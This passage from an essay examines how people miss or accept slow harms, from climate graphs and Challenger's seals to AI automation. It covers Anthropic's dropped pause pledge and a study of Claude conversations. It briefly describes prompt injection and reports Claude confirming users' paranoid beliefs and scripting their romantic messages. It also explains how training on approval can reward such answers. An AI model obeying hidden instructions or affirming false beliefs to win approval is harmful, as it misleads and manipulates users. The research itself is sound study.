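Memory can't be the whole explanation, because even when people can see a whole record at once, the way it is presented affects how serious a gradual change seems. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers built the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

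Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. The average was 6.6 for those who saw temperatures and 7.5 for those who saw the lake. Those who saw only the lake also thought the temperature had changed more than the other group did. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the difference in the main rating as 0.40 standard deviations, which is moderate.

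Liu and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with new participants. They got it again when they drew a trend line through the temperatures, so the participants hadn't simply failed to see that temperatures were rising. When they used records from five real lakes, the averages were 6.7 and 7.8.

A second experiment, with 398 people, suggests a reason. Liu and colleagues asked whether the record had ever departed sharply from its usual pattern. Among people who saw temperatures, 56% said yes, compared with 73% of those who saw the lake. Everyone who said yes was mistaken, because the researchers had generated both records with a constant rate of change. People who thought they had seen a sudden shift also rated the impact higher, at 7.65 on average against 6.7 for the rest. This doesn't prove that the illusion raised the ratings, since people who already thought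 the impact was large may have been more likely to report a shift.

Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a Bayesian model, which uses the rules of probability to work out where a sudden shift is most likely to be. For each year i, the model compares how well the data fit one pattern up to that year and another pattern after it:

P(shift at i, given the data) ∝ P(shift at i) × P(data up to i, given the first pattern) × P(data after i, given the second pattern)

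The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Before using the data, the model gives every year the same probability. For the lake, each pattern is a probability of freezing. For temperature, each pattern is an average plus ordinary variation around it, and a gradual change can fit within that variation.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that ten winters in a row are each 1 degree warmer than the old average. If winter temperatures normally vary with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, those ten winters are only about 1.7 times as likely if the average has risen by a degree as if it has stayed the same. An observer could reasonably put them down to chance. If the standard deviation is only 1 degree, the same ten winters are about 148 times as likely if the average has risen.

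The lake record has no separate allowance for variation, so a run of winters without ice is either bad luck or a sign that the chance of freezing has fallen. The longer the run, the less plausible bad luck becomes.

The model behaved much like the participants. Its probabilities tended to bunch around particular years for the lake and to spread out for temperature. When Liu and colleagues made it assume that temperature varied less than it really did, it became more sensitive to small changes, and its probabilities for temperature bunched more tightly too.

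The model's reasoning is perfect only if we assume that a sudden shift happened, and these records contained none. The lake graph therefore seems to have raised concern partly by giving a false impression. The rating question also had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether 7.5 was more accurate than 6.6. People who saw the temperatures were hardly indifferent, since 6.6 is well above the middle of the scale.

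The lake may also have affected people more because they could imagine losing the skating. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same yes-or-no graph plainer labels, "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The change in labels mattered only when the trend was unclear, so emotion explains at most part of the result. Yes-or-no markers might also make the spread of AI easier to notice, though they could suggest sudden shifts that never happened.

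The participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, whereas the lender's committee would get its figures one quarter at a time. If the automated share varied by several points between quarters for unrelated reasons, even a careful committee could mistake a trend of 2 points a quarter for noise for a while. To see the trend, the committee would need to look at many quarters together, and people with a short baseline don't make that comparison.

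### Gradual change in plain view

People can miss gradual change even when there is no noise and they only have to remember a few seconds. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one thing changed over 12 seconds. A chimney might fade from a roof, or an object might change colour. The participants knew something would change, and their only task was to find it.

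Other participants saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the altered photograph. A small control group saw one photograph replace the other instantly. The table shows the share of changes each group found. The last row is for people who saw only one photograph and guessed what might change.

| | Object appeared or disappeared | Object changed colour |
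|---|---|---|
| Instant change | 97% | 92% |
| Gradual change over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Blank screen between the photographs | 57% | 41% |
| Guess from a single photograph | 16% | 20% |

Almost everyone could see these changes when they happened suddenly. When the same changes happened gradually, people missed about a third of the changes to objects and more than two-thirds of the changes to colour. Bigger changes weren't reliably easier to find, even though some covered nearly a tenth of the picture or more.

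People were better at spotting colour changes when a blank screen hid the change than when they could watch all of it. That difference is only just statistically significant and comes from 12 people in each group, so it needs caution. For objects, people did better when they could watch, but that difference could easily be chance. A half-faded chimney looks strange in a photograph, which may have given those participants a clue, whereas an object halfway between two colours looks normal.

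Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a continuous scene don't memorise it because they trust any change to catch their eye, while people who expect an interruption know they will have to remember the scene. One participant in an early trial worked this out and, partway through, began to study the picture at the start, close their eyes until the end, and then compare the final picture with that fixed baseline.

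These experiments lasted seconds, so they provide little direct evidence about changes that take decades. But the false confidence that Simons and colleagues describe could also affect organisations. A manager who assumes that any serious decline in the staff's judgement would be obvious has little reason to test that judgement now and keep the results. Without those results, the manager will have no baseline for later comparison.

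### Changes that began before people arrived

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described what he called shifting baseline syndrome, in which people lose knowledge of the past and keep updating their idea of normal, so they underestimate long-term change. In *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) describe this shift as happening between generations, and add that people may even stop believing old stories about how large or plentiful some animals used to be.

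*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports interviews with fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Among older fishers who used nets from the beach, 73% recognised that one species of shark had been overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. As the most valuable fish declined, crews moved on to species that earlier fishers had ignored or used only as bait, and these became the main catch. A newcomer would have seen a working fishery with plenty to catch and no obvious sign that anything was missing.

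*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports a similar pattern in Mexico, where older fishers tended to describe a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones did. Interviews alone can't show whether younger fishers underestimate the decline or older ones remember the past as better than it was, so independent records are needed.

*Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (Anthropocene, 2020) describes a study of British birds that made that comparison. The researchers asked people how the numbers of several species had changed. Older participants were more likely to have an accurate idea of the decline of the house sparrow and the tree pipit, and more likely to support conservation. This is better evidence that younger people had lost information, at least about these two species. A few participants knew roughly how common the birds were now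 but remembered no change, so people can live through a decline without remembering it.

The syndrome doesn't appear everywhere. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental* (2021) reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who worked on bird conservation in England. More experienced people did not differ significantly from less experienced people in their estimates of how common six species were, had been at their peak or should be. The researchers calculated that any effect a larger study found would probably be too small to matter much in practice.

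One possible reason is that people who manage and monitor birds can look up old counts, while a beginner on a fishing boat has only the crew's stories. The interviews didn't test this. If this is right, good records can largely replace long memories, and the cases to worry about are those where nobody kept records.

Generations can also be much shorter in an organisation than in a fishing village. If a fifth of the lender's staff leave each year, regardless of how long they have worked there, only about 11% of the original staff remain after ten years. Everyone else arrived when some automation was already normal. When the few who remember the old arrangement say how well it worked, their colleagues may not quite believe them.

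### Seeing more of a problem as it becomes rarer

If people judge things against recent experience, they should also make the opposite mistake when a problem is shrinking. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found just that. (This is the Daniel Gilbert who wrote about why climate change causes so little alarm.)

In their first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to reduce the share from the blue half of the range for some of the students, taking it from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students' idea of blue expanded, and they started calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

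The effect still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, when they asked students to answer consistently, and when they offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. It also appeared in more serious judgements. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would earlier have allowed.

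This result seems to count against the idea that people overlook slow harm, since participants kept finding a problem after most of it had gone. Levari and colleagues think this may help explain why so many people believe the world is getting worse. The result also means that growing public concern is weak evidence that a harm is growing, because people may be objecting to things they used to accept.

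Levari and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, raising the proportion of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and students became less likely to call a dot blue. Judging each case against recent ones can therefore lead people to count too many cases or too few. We should expect people to object to more borderline cases while a harm is becoming rarer, and to let more of them pass while it is becoming more common. Slow harm from AI would fit the second pattern for as long as it was increasing.

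The experiments give no reason to think that slowness makes this particular mistake worse, because cutting the number of blue dots suddenly had about as large an effect as cutting it gradually. The change also mostly affected how people judged dots near the middle of the range. The lender's reviewers might gradually come to accept a doubtful refusal, but they would probably still object if the system turned down somebody with a secure job and no debts.

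When examples of a category become rare, people sometimes narrow the category rather than widen it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in most research on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare and become more reluctant to count an ambiguous item as a target. The lender might see both effects. An inspector searching thousands of files for a few wrongful refusals might miss a larger share of them as they became rarer, while a colleague who receives doubtful files one by one might judge more of them to be wrongful.

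The evidence for the original effect is fairly good but rests mostly on small groups. The first six experiments each had between 21 and 91 participants, all students at Harvard. Levari and colleagues got the basic result repeatedly, and other researchers have since extended it. For example, Sean Devine of McGill University and his colleagues found that an excess of thin bodies can change which weights people consider normal for women (reported in Dolan, 2022, *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin*). In *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a proposal to repeat the original study, FORRT describes the effect as robust but asks for new data, ideally from laboratories.

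Levari and colleagues measured the effect by comparing how people judged the same colour early and late in the experiment, and this method is useful in its own right. Suppose a panel at the lender flags 20 unfair refusals every month for ten years. The system may have been equally unfair throughout, or it may have become much worse while the panel became more tolerant. The lender could find out by mixing some files from the first year in with the new ones, without telling the panel which were which. If the panel now approved refusals that it had once flagged, it would have become more tolerant, and a steady count of 20 would mean that the number of refusals the original panel would have called unfair had grown.

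## Why change that is seen comes to be accepted

Good records can make a slow change visible, but people who see it may still let it continue. They may prefer the present arrangement simply because they already have it, or they may stop regarding small exceptions to a rule as exceptions after seeing many of them end well. People can also end up with a result they hate without making either mistake, because each step towards it, considered alone, was worth taking.

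### The advantage of the current arrangement

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about hypothetical decisions. In one question, students chose among four ways to split a national road safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. Only some students learned which of the four the government was already using. Each student saw only one version of the question, and nothing in it suggested that changing the budget would cost anything.

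The table shows how many students chose each split.

| Split between cars and highways | When it was the current budget | When there was no current budget | When another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60% and 40% | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50% and 50% | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30% and 70% | 54% | 39% | 28% |

Every split was most popular when it was the current budget. The groups were small, with only 28 students in the group with no current budget, and the difference for the even split could easily be due to chance. Across the questionnaire, being the current option gave a statistically significant advantage, by a fairly lenient test, in 31 of 54 comparisons.

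In another question, students had to divide water between a town and nearby farmers during a drought. Those who read that the last commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average. Those who read that he had given the town 300,000 gave it 200,000. A difference of 200,000 in the old figure changed the average decision by about 50,000, so the old figure influenced the students, but they still moved well away from it.

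When the researchers explained the results afterwards, most students readily believed that people in general behaved this way but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves.

These students knew very little about road safety, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser accept that some may have assumed the government had good reasons for its budget. Relying on that assumption would be sensible, so the experiment shows a preference for the status quo more clearly than it shows a bias.

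Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, and found good support for the effect in three. The effect was strongest for the road safety budget, where each of the four splits was significantly more popular when presented as the current budget than as an alternative. It was weak or absent when people chose the colour of a car.

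Xiao and colleagues suggest that most people know which colours they like, whereas a public budget is a difficult subject and people may assume that many others have already checked it. They did not test this explanation. If it's right, we should expect a strong preference for the status quo in decisions about automating government, since few people have firm views on this and most would assume somebody had already checked.

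### Against AI before adoption and for it afterwards

Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated from their results that if people would split evenly between two options with neither in place, about 59% will choose whichever one they already have. By the same estimate, an option that only 39% would choose with neither in place could still win narrowly if it were the current one.

Suppose a country's benefits agency is considering letting software decide applications, and the public would be evenly divided if it had no history with either system. While staff make the decisions, 59% of people would oppose the software. A few years after the agency adopts it, 59% would want to keep it. A politician could easily conclude that experience had changed people's minds, even if nobody had learned anything about how well the software works. These figures are extrapolated from students' answers to questionnaires,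 and Samuelson and Zeckhauser call their own extrapolation, which is about elections, a metaphor.

Real choices show a similar pattern. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and the other with less reliable service at lower rates. About 60% of the first group preferred the service they had, and only 5.7% wanted the other group's. In the second group, 58% preferred what they had and 5.8% wanted the more reliable service. The groups may have had different needs to begin with, but it would be surprising if those needs happened to match their service so closely.

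Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at health insurance at Harvard, where employees could change plan every year but only about 3% did. Among staff aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had joined before 1980 were in the plan that dominated then, compared with 23% of new arrivals. Some of the longer-serving employees may have had a good reason to stay, such as a doctor they liked. Newer plans grew mainly because new staff chose them; few existing staff switched. AI could spread through an organisation in the same way, with hardly anyone changing their mind.

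A preference for the status quo can help a slow change along. Samuelson and Zeckhauser define the status quo as doing nothing or keeping to one's previous decision. Normally these are the same, but they differ when something is already changing. The lender's committee, for example, would have had to act to keep the automated share at 10%. People who are reluctant to interfere will therefore tend to let a trend continue, even if they would have preferred the level where it started.

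### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose two tests to help decide whether a preference for the status quo is a bias, which is difficult to tell. They were writing about human enhancement. Many people think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent, even by a safe method. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be good to make everyone less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks it would, so those who oppose the increase are left claiming that the present level of intelligence is better than one slightly higher or lower.

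The same question applies to the share of public decisions that machines make. Suppose software decides 20% of the benefits agency's applications, and critics oppose a plan to raise this to 40%. Someone applying the test would ask them whether a cut to 10% would be an improvement. If they say yes, they consistently hold that less automation is better. Otherwise, they need to explain why 20% happens to be about right.

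Bostrom and Ord, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal Test*, demand an explanation because a quantity like this could take many values, and only a few of them can be better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if the current value were one of those. But the critics may have a good explanation. Perhaps 20% of applications depend only on the applicant's age and address, and all the others require judgement.

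The test is equally useful against people who want to keep AI. If, twenty years later, software decides 80% of applications and officials oppose a cut to 60%, someone should ask them whether 100% would be even better. If they don't think so, they have to explain what is special about 80%.

Bostrom and Ord's second test, the double reversal test, addresses the objection critics might raise that any change in intelligence, up or down, would be disruptive. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's intelligence. A safe and permanent treatment can raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and most people would agree to use it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they ever were. Anyone who thinks people shouldn't damage their own brains to get back to the original level has a strong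 reason to think that the treatment would have been a good idea even without the chemical.

The agency might get 1,000 applications a month, of which software decides 200. A recession then brings in another 1,000 complicated applications a month that only staff can decide, so the software's share falls from 20% to 10%. The agency restores it to 20% by giving software 200 more of the simpler cases. When the recession ends, the complicated applications stop, and software is deciding 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. If the critics think the agency should now return the extra 200 to staff, they do prefer 20%. If they would leave things alone, they are accepting the 40% they opposed before the recession, and they need to explain what has changed.

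The double reversal test has a problem when it is applied to slow harm. By the end of the recession, the people who used to decide those 200 cases may have retired or forgotten how. The critics might then leave the cases with the software because retraining staff would be expensive, while still believing that the agency should never have handed them over. Their answer would show how hard it is to go back, not that 40% was a good level. The test is more convincing where a change is easy to undo.

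Clarke (2016) argues that the first test needs modifying, that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof. The share of public decisions that are automated shows why some caution is necessary. It combines decisions about parking permits with decisions about child custody, and someone could reasonably want more automation for permits and less for custody while having no opinion about the total.

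### Good reasons to keep things as they are

Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo can be legitimate. The most obvious reason is that changing takes money and effort. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of the hundreds of languages that survive although one universal language would in principle be more convenient. To adopt software, the benefits agency would have to buy new equipment and retrain staff, and applicants would be confused for a while.

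Uncertainty is another good reason. The agency knows roughly what mistakes its staff make, but a new system might make mistakes nobody has thought of, and might repeat them in every similar case. Investigating alternatives also takes time and money, so someone who once compared them carefully may be right to stay with their choice until circumstances change, even if they have forgotten the details.

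All of these reasons can count against a change at first and later count in favour of keeping it. Once software has decided applications for ten years, its faults are the familiar ones, and going back to human staff is expensive and uncertain. The reasons for keeping the software may then be good, but the earlier steps created them. So the agency could be right not to reverse the change now, even if it was wrong to let it happen.

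Some philosophers go further and defend the preference itself. Jacob Nebel argued in a 2015 article that status-quo bias can be fully rational. One basis for this is the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Most people would not swap an old friend for a new one with slightly better qualities, and it would be odd to call this an error.

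Cohen's argument seems right about friends, and perhaps about some institutions. A town might reasonably want to keep a local office where the staff know people by name, even if a website would be faster. The argument is much less plausible about percentages, because nobody cherishes the fact that software decides 20% of applications. It also isn't limited to human institutions, since people who grow up with an AI adviser and come to value it would have the same reason to keep it.

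### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

People can accept a situation they don't like. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had warned that cold weather might stop the seals working.

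In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) argues that NASA had come over years to regard damage to the seals as normal. After ten years of research in the records, she rejects the usual account that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overruled the engineers.

The shuttle's designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them. They justified flying again by pointing to tests suggesting that even a more badly damaged ring would hold, and to the second ring behind the first. After the following flights landed safely, engineers expected some erosion, and when they found slightly more, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

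NASA openly acknowledged each warning sign, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk before the next launch. But each review started from the result of the previous one, so a cautious standard in 1977 had become a very risky one by 1986 without anyone at NASA quite realising it had changed. The lender's committee also had a moving baseline, but at NASA the rule for judging danger moved.

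In *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, Geraghty describes how the temperature limit also softened. A refusal to launch below 53°F became a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". The temperature at launch was about 36°F.

A successful flight is some evidence that the shuttle is safe, so NASA was not foolish to count it, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on each flight, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Those 24 flights couldn't show that the shuttle was safe, because a very dangerous shuttle would have had a substantial chance of the same record.

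NASA later repeated the pattern with another shuttle, Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles during earlier launches without causing a disaster, but in 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia and its crew. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025) reports that a woman in tears told Vaughan, "I can't believe we did this again," at a NASA lunch afterwards.

People often use Vaughan's idea too broadly. It applies only when a group repeatedly departs from a standard, takes a run of harmless outcomes as permission, and loses sight of how far the standard has moved. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule therefore doesn't qualify. Neither do the Americans in Moore and colleagues' study who stopped remarking on unusual weather, because getting used to something unpleasant isn't enough.

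### Normalisation of deviance in AI

In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Their main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI system that reads them may obey them as if they came from its owner. Willison asks whether anyone will care about this weakness until it does real economic harm that makes headlines.

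Part of the pattern is clearly there. The weakness is well known, companies have kept giving AI systems access to private data, and for a long time nothing very bad happened as a result. It is harder to say whether standards have moved. Vaughan could use NASA's review records to compare what engineers accepted in 1977 with what they accepted in 1986. The case about AI rests on examples and on the similarity to NASA. Making it as strong as hers would require a company's early rules about what an AI system may do without permission, and a record of the exceptions it later approved and why.

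A company may also give an AI system more freedom because the system has become more reliable, which would be learning from experience. The change would count as normalisation only if the company relaxed its rules because nothing had gone wrong yet, without checking whether the weakness was still there.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The AI company Anthropic provides a better documented case, though people disagree about how to interpret it. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

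Anthropic told reporters that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic also said the thresholds between levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. The company replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It might still pause, but only under conditions that depend partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is.

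Any of the forty lenders could make the same argument about competition. That argument may well be true, but if every developer acts on it, none of them pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. It also leaves out how a promise can influence other people. GovAI notes that safety frameworks of this kind were a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi writes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. But he appreciates the company's honesty, and thinks officially breaking a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and says the old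 text was clearly presented as unconditional.

Of the ways in which people fail to respond to a harmful change, Anthropic's decision to relax a standard looks most like noticing a danger and feeling unable to act alone. On the public evidence, it was not normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense, because Anthropic announced the change on a particular day and said what it was giving up. Its main reason also differed from NASA's. NASA accepted damaged seals because earlier flights with damaged seals had landed safely, whereas Anthropic blamed its competitors and the absence of regulation. Announcing a change lets outsiders object to it, but the change can still be a bad one if their objections go unanswered.

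This assessment could change if Anthropic was already deciding by argument in practice, whatever its policy said, a possibility Zvi raises. The new policy would then have made an existing departure official, which is closer to what happened at NASA. Only the company's internal decisions about earlier models could settle this. An ambiguous threshold would also make such drift easier, because a company can judge each new model to be just short of it.

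Anthropic keeps a public list of every version of the policy and, for several of them, publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes. This is much better than having no record. But by 8 July 2026 the company had issued four more versions, and a reader who compares each version only with the one before it, and never with the 2023 version, could miss how much the policy had changed.

### The self-torturer

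Even careful, unbiased people can accept a series of small steps that leads somewhere they don't want to be. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week the man can move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he takes the money every time. In the end he has $10 million and would happily give it all back to be free of the pain.

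In the version that Philosophy Etc (2011) gives, the man can try out all the settings every week before he decides, so he has a perfect fixed baseline and knows exactly how bad the higher settings are. None of the problems that make slow change hard to see affect him. Yet each week he still faces the same offer, and taken on its own it is a good one.

His preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. One response is that he must be valuing the steps wrongly. If he would pay more than $10 million to get from 1,000 back to 0, and the harms simply add up, then the average step did him more than $10,000 worth of harm, even though no step seemed to harm him. On this view, he should change his preferences once he sees where they lead.

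Quinn thought the man's preferences were reasonable and that his mistake was deciding one week at a time. According to *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Quinn's solution requires some resoluteness. The man should choose a sensible stopping point at the beginning and stop when he gets there, even though the next step will look as attractive as all the others did. The exact point will be somewhat arbitrary, since if he picks 200 he could have picked 201, but he will be much better off than if he had none.

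The University of Reading's *Why long-term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) uses the puzzle to help explain slow action on climate change, and the puzzle fits delegation to AI at least as well. Each extra application the benefits agency hands over saves some money and may make no noticeable difference to anyone's ability to do the work. If Quinn is right, the agency should decide before it starts how far to go, and should not reopen the question every quarter just because the next step seems to do little harm.

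Under Quinn's principle, an earlier plan still binds only if it was reasonable and correctly anticipated the later facts. Anthropic's defenders can say that its pledge fails this condition, because the 2023 policy did not anticipate how fierce competition would become or how little regulation there would be. Critics can reply that a pledge to pause is only worth making because pausing may be hard, and that competition was the most predictable difficulty. Both sides could accept Quinn's principle, because their disagreement is about what the company could have expected in 2023.

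### The tyranny of small decisions

The self-torturer is one person, who can at least make a plan and keep to it. In his 1966 essay on the "tyranny of small decisions", the economist Alfred Kahn described a case in which nobody could do this, the end of passenger rail service to Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers, but many travellers preferred to drive, fly or take the bus when conditions were good. The railway eventually stopped its passenger service because it could not cover its costs. People had chosen how to travel on particular days without ever deciding that they wanted to do without the railway.

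Suppose, using invented numbers, that the trains lose $30,000 a year, and that 10,000 residents would each pay $5 a year to know that a train will run in a snowstorm. Keeping the service is worth $50,000 a year to them, more than it loses. But tickets only charge people for the journeys they make, so the railway never receives that money and closes a service that the town would have paid to keep.

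Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes a passage in which Kahn makes the general point that a hundred consumers may each choose something but would not necessarily vote for the combined result. Sometimes they would, and then the small decisions have done no harm.

The benefits agency could lose its human staff in the same way. Most applicants might choose the automated service because it replies in a minute. They would hope never to need the local office, but would want it to be there if something went wrong. As visits fell, the agency would close one office after another. An applicant who understood this could not prevent the closures by visiting more often, and neither a longer record nor more willpower would help.

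To solve this kind of problem, people need to make one large decision together. Living Economics observes that markets offer consumers small decisions and only governments can offer voters big ones, but that governments often fail to do so because of special interests or a lack of foresight. Forty lenders could perhaps reach a joint decision through their trade association, though they might care more about their costs than about borrowers.

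The timing of such a vote matters because, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser found, people tend to favour whatever is already in place. While the offices are open, voters would be deciding whether to give them up. After the last one has closed, they would be deciding whether to pay for new buildings and train new staff, and some of them would never have spoken to a human official about their benefits.

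## What has been measured of slow harms from AI

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published measurements of several smaller changes that handing an institution's decisions to AI would involve. They studied what people let a chatbot decide for them, how well doctors work without AI once they are used to it, whether people's writing is becoming more alike, and whether companies still hire beginners. Most of the results also have an innocent explanation, which is sometimes the better one. Nobody has yet followed a lender or a benefits agency for ten years while it handed its decisions to AI.

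### Letting a chatbot decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, to look for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

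Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or, short of time, she might ask it to write her public comment, which might then misstate her position.

The definition leaves out a lot of ordinary dependence. Sailors who forget how to steer by the stars because they have satellite navigation have lost a skill, but they still know where they are and can go where they want. It also excludes deferring to a good doctor. The definition applies to one person in one situation, whereas gradual disempowerment is about society as a whole.

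A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed dubious beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to it. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings came within one level of a human's when tested. This test is lenient because there are only four levels, and a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

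| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
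| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed over dozens of messages that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on the user. In others, it wrote people's romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

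Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these users would have been better off without AI. Friends also confirm each other's suspicions and tell each other to leave their partners.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. They used these conversations because Anthropic keeps them for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The same model applied the same instructions to old and new conversations, so the rise can't come from reviewers becoming stricter.

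The rise could come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 400 are complaints about basic failures and another 50, or 5% of the total, show potential for disempowerment. If a better model then removes all 400 complaints and nothing else changes, the share rises to 50 out of 600, or 8.3%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. The rise appeared within the riskiest topics too, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. But complaints could have become rarer within those topics as well.

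The gradual-harm view predicts that the share will keep rising as people get used to relying on AI. One year of data is too little to test this, especially since signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell.

### When users approve of the harm

Among rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because they had come back to say they regretted it. People noticed the harm when a message backfired, but people who hold a false belief think it is true.

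Approval matters because developers use it in training. People say which of several answers they prefer, and a second AI system, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose many users ask whether their partner is manipulative. If 70% approve of an answer that says yes and tells them to leave, and 60% approve of one that asks what they want from the relationship, training on approval favours the first answer. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting a chatbot that ends relationships. The company would see its approval figures improve, but approval is only a proxy for help.

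Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also favoured disempowering ones. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, collected 32 answers from Claude to each, and picked the answer the preference model scored highest. Choosing answers this way didn't raise or lower the share of disempowering ones much. However, the model that graded the answers for disempowerment was inconsistent, which could have hidden a real effect.

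The approval figures are limited too, because users rated whole conversations and never saw what a more cautious chatbot would have said. These users may tend to give high ratings when they are upset and feel listened to.

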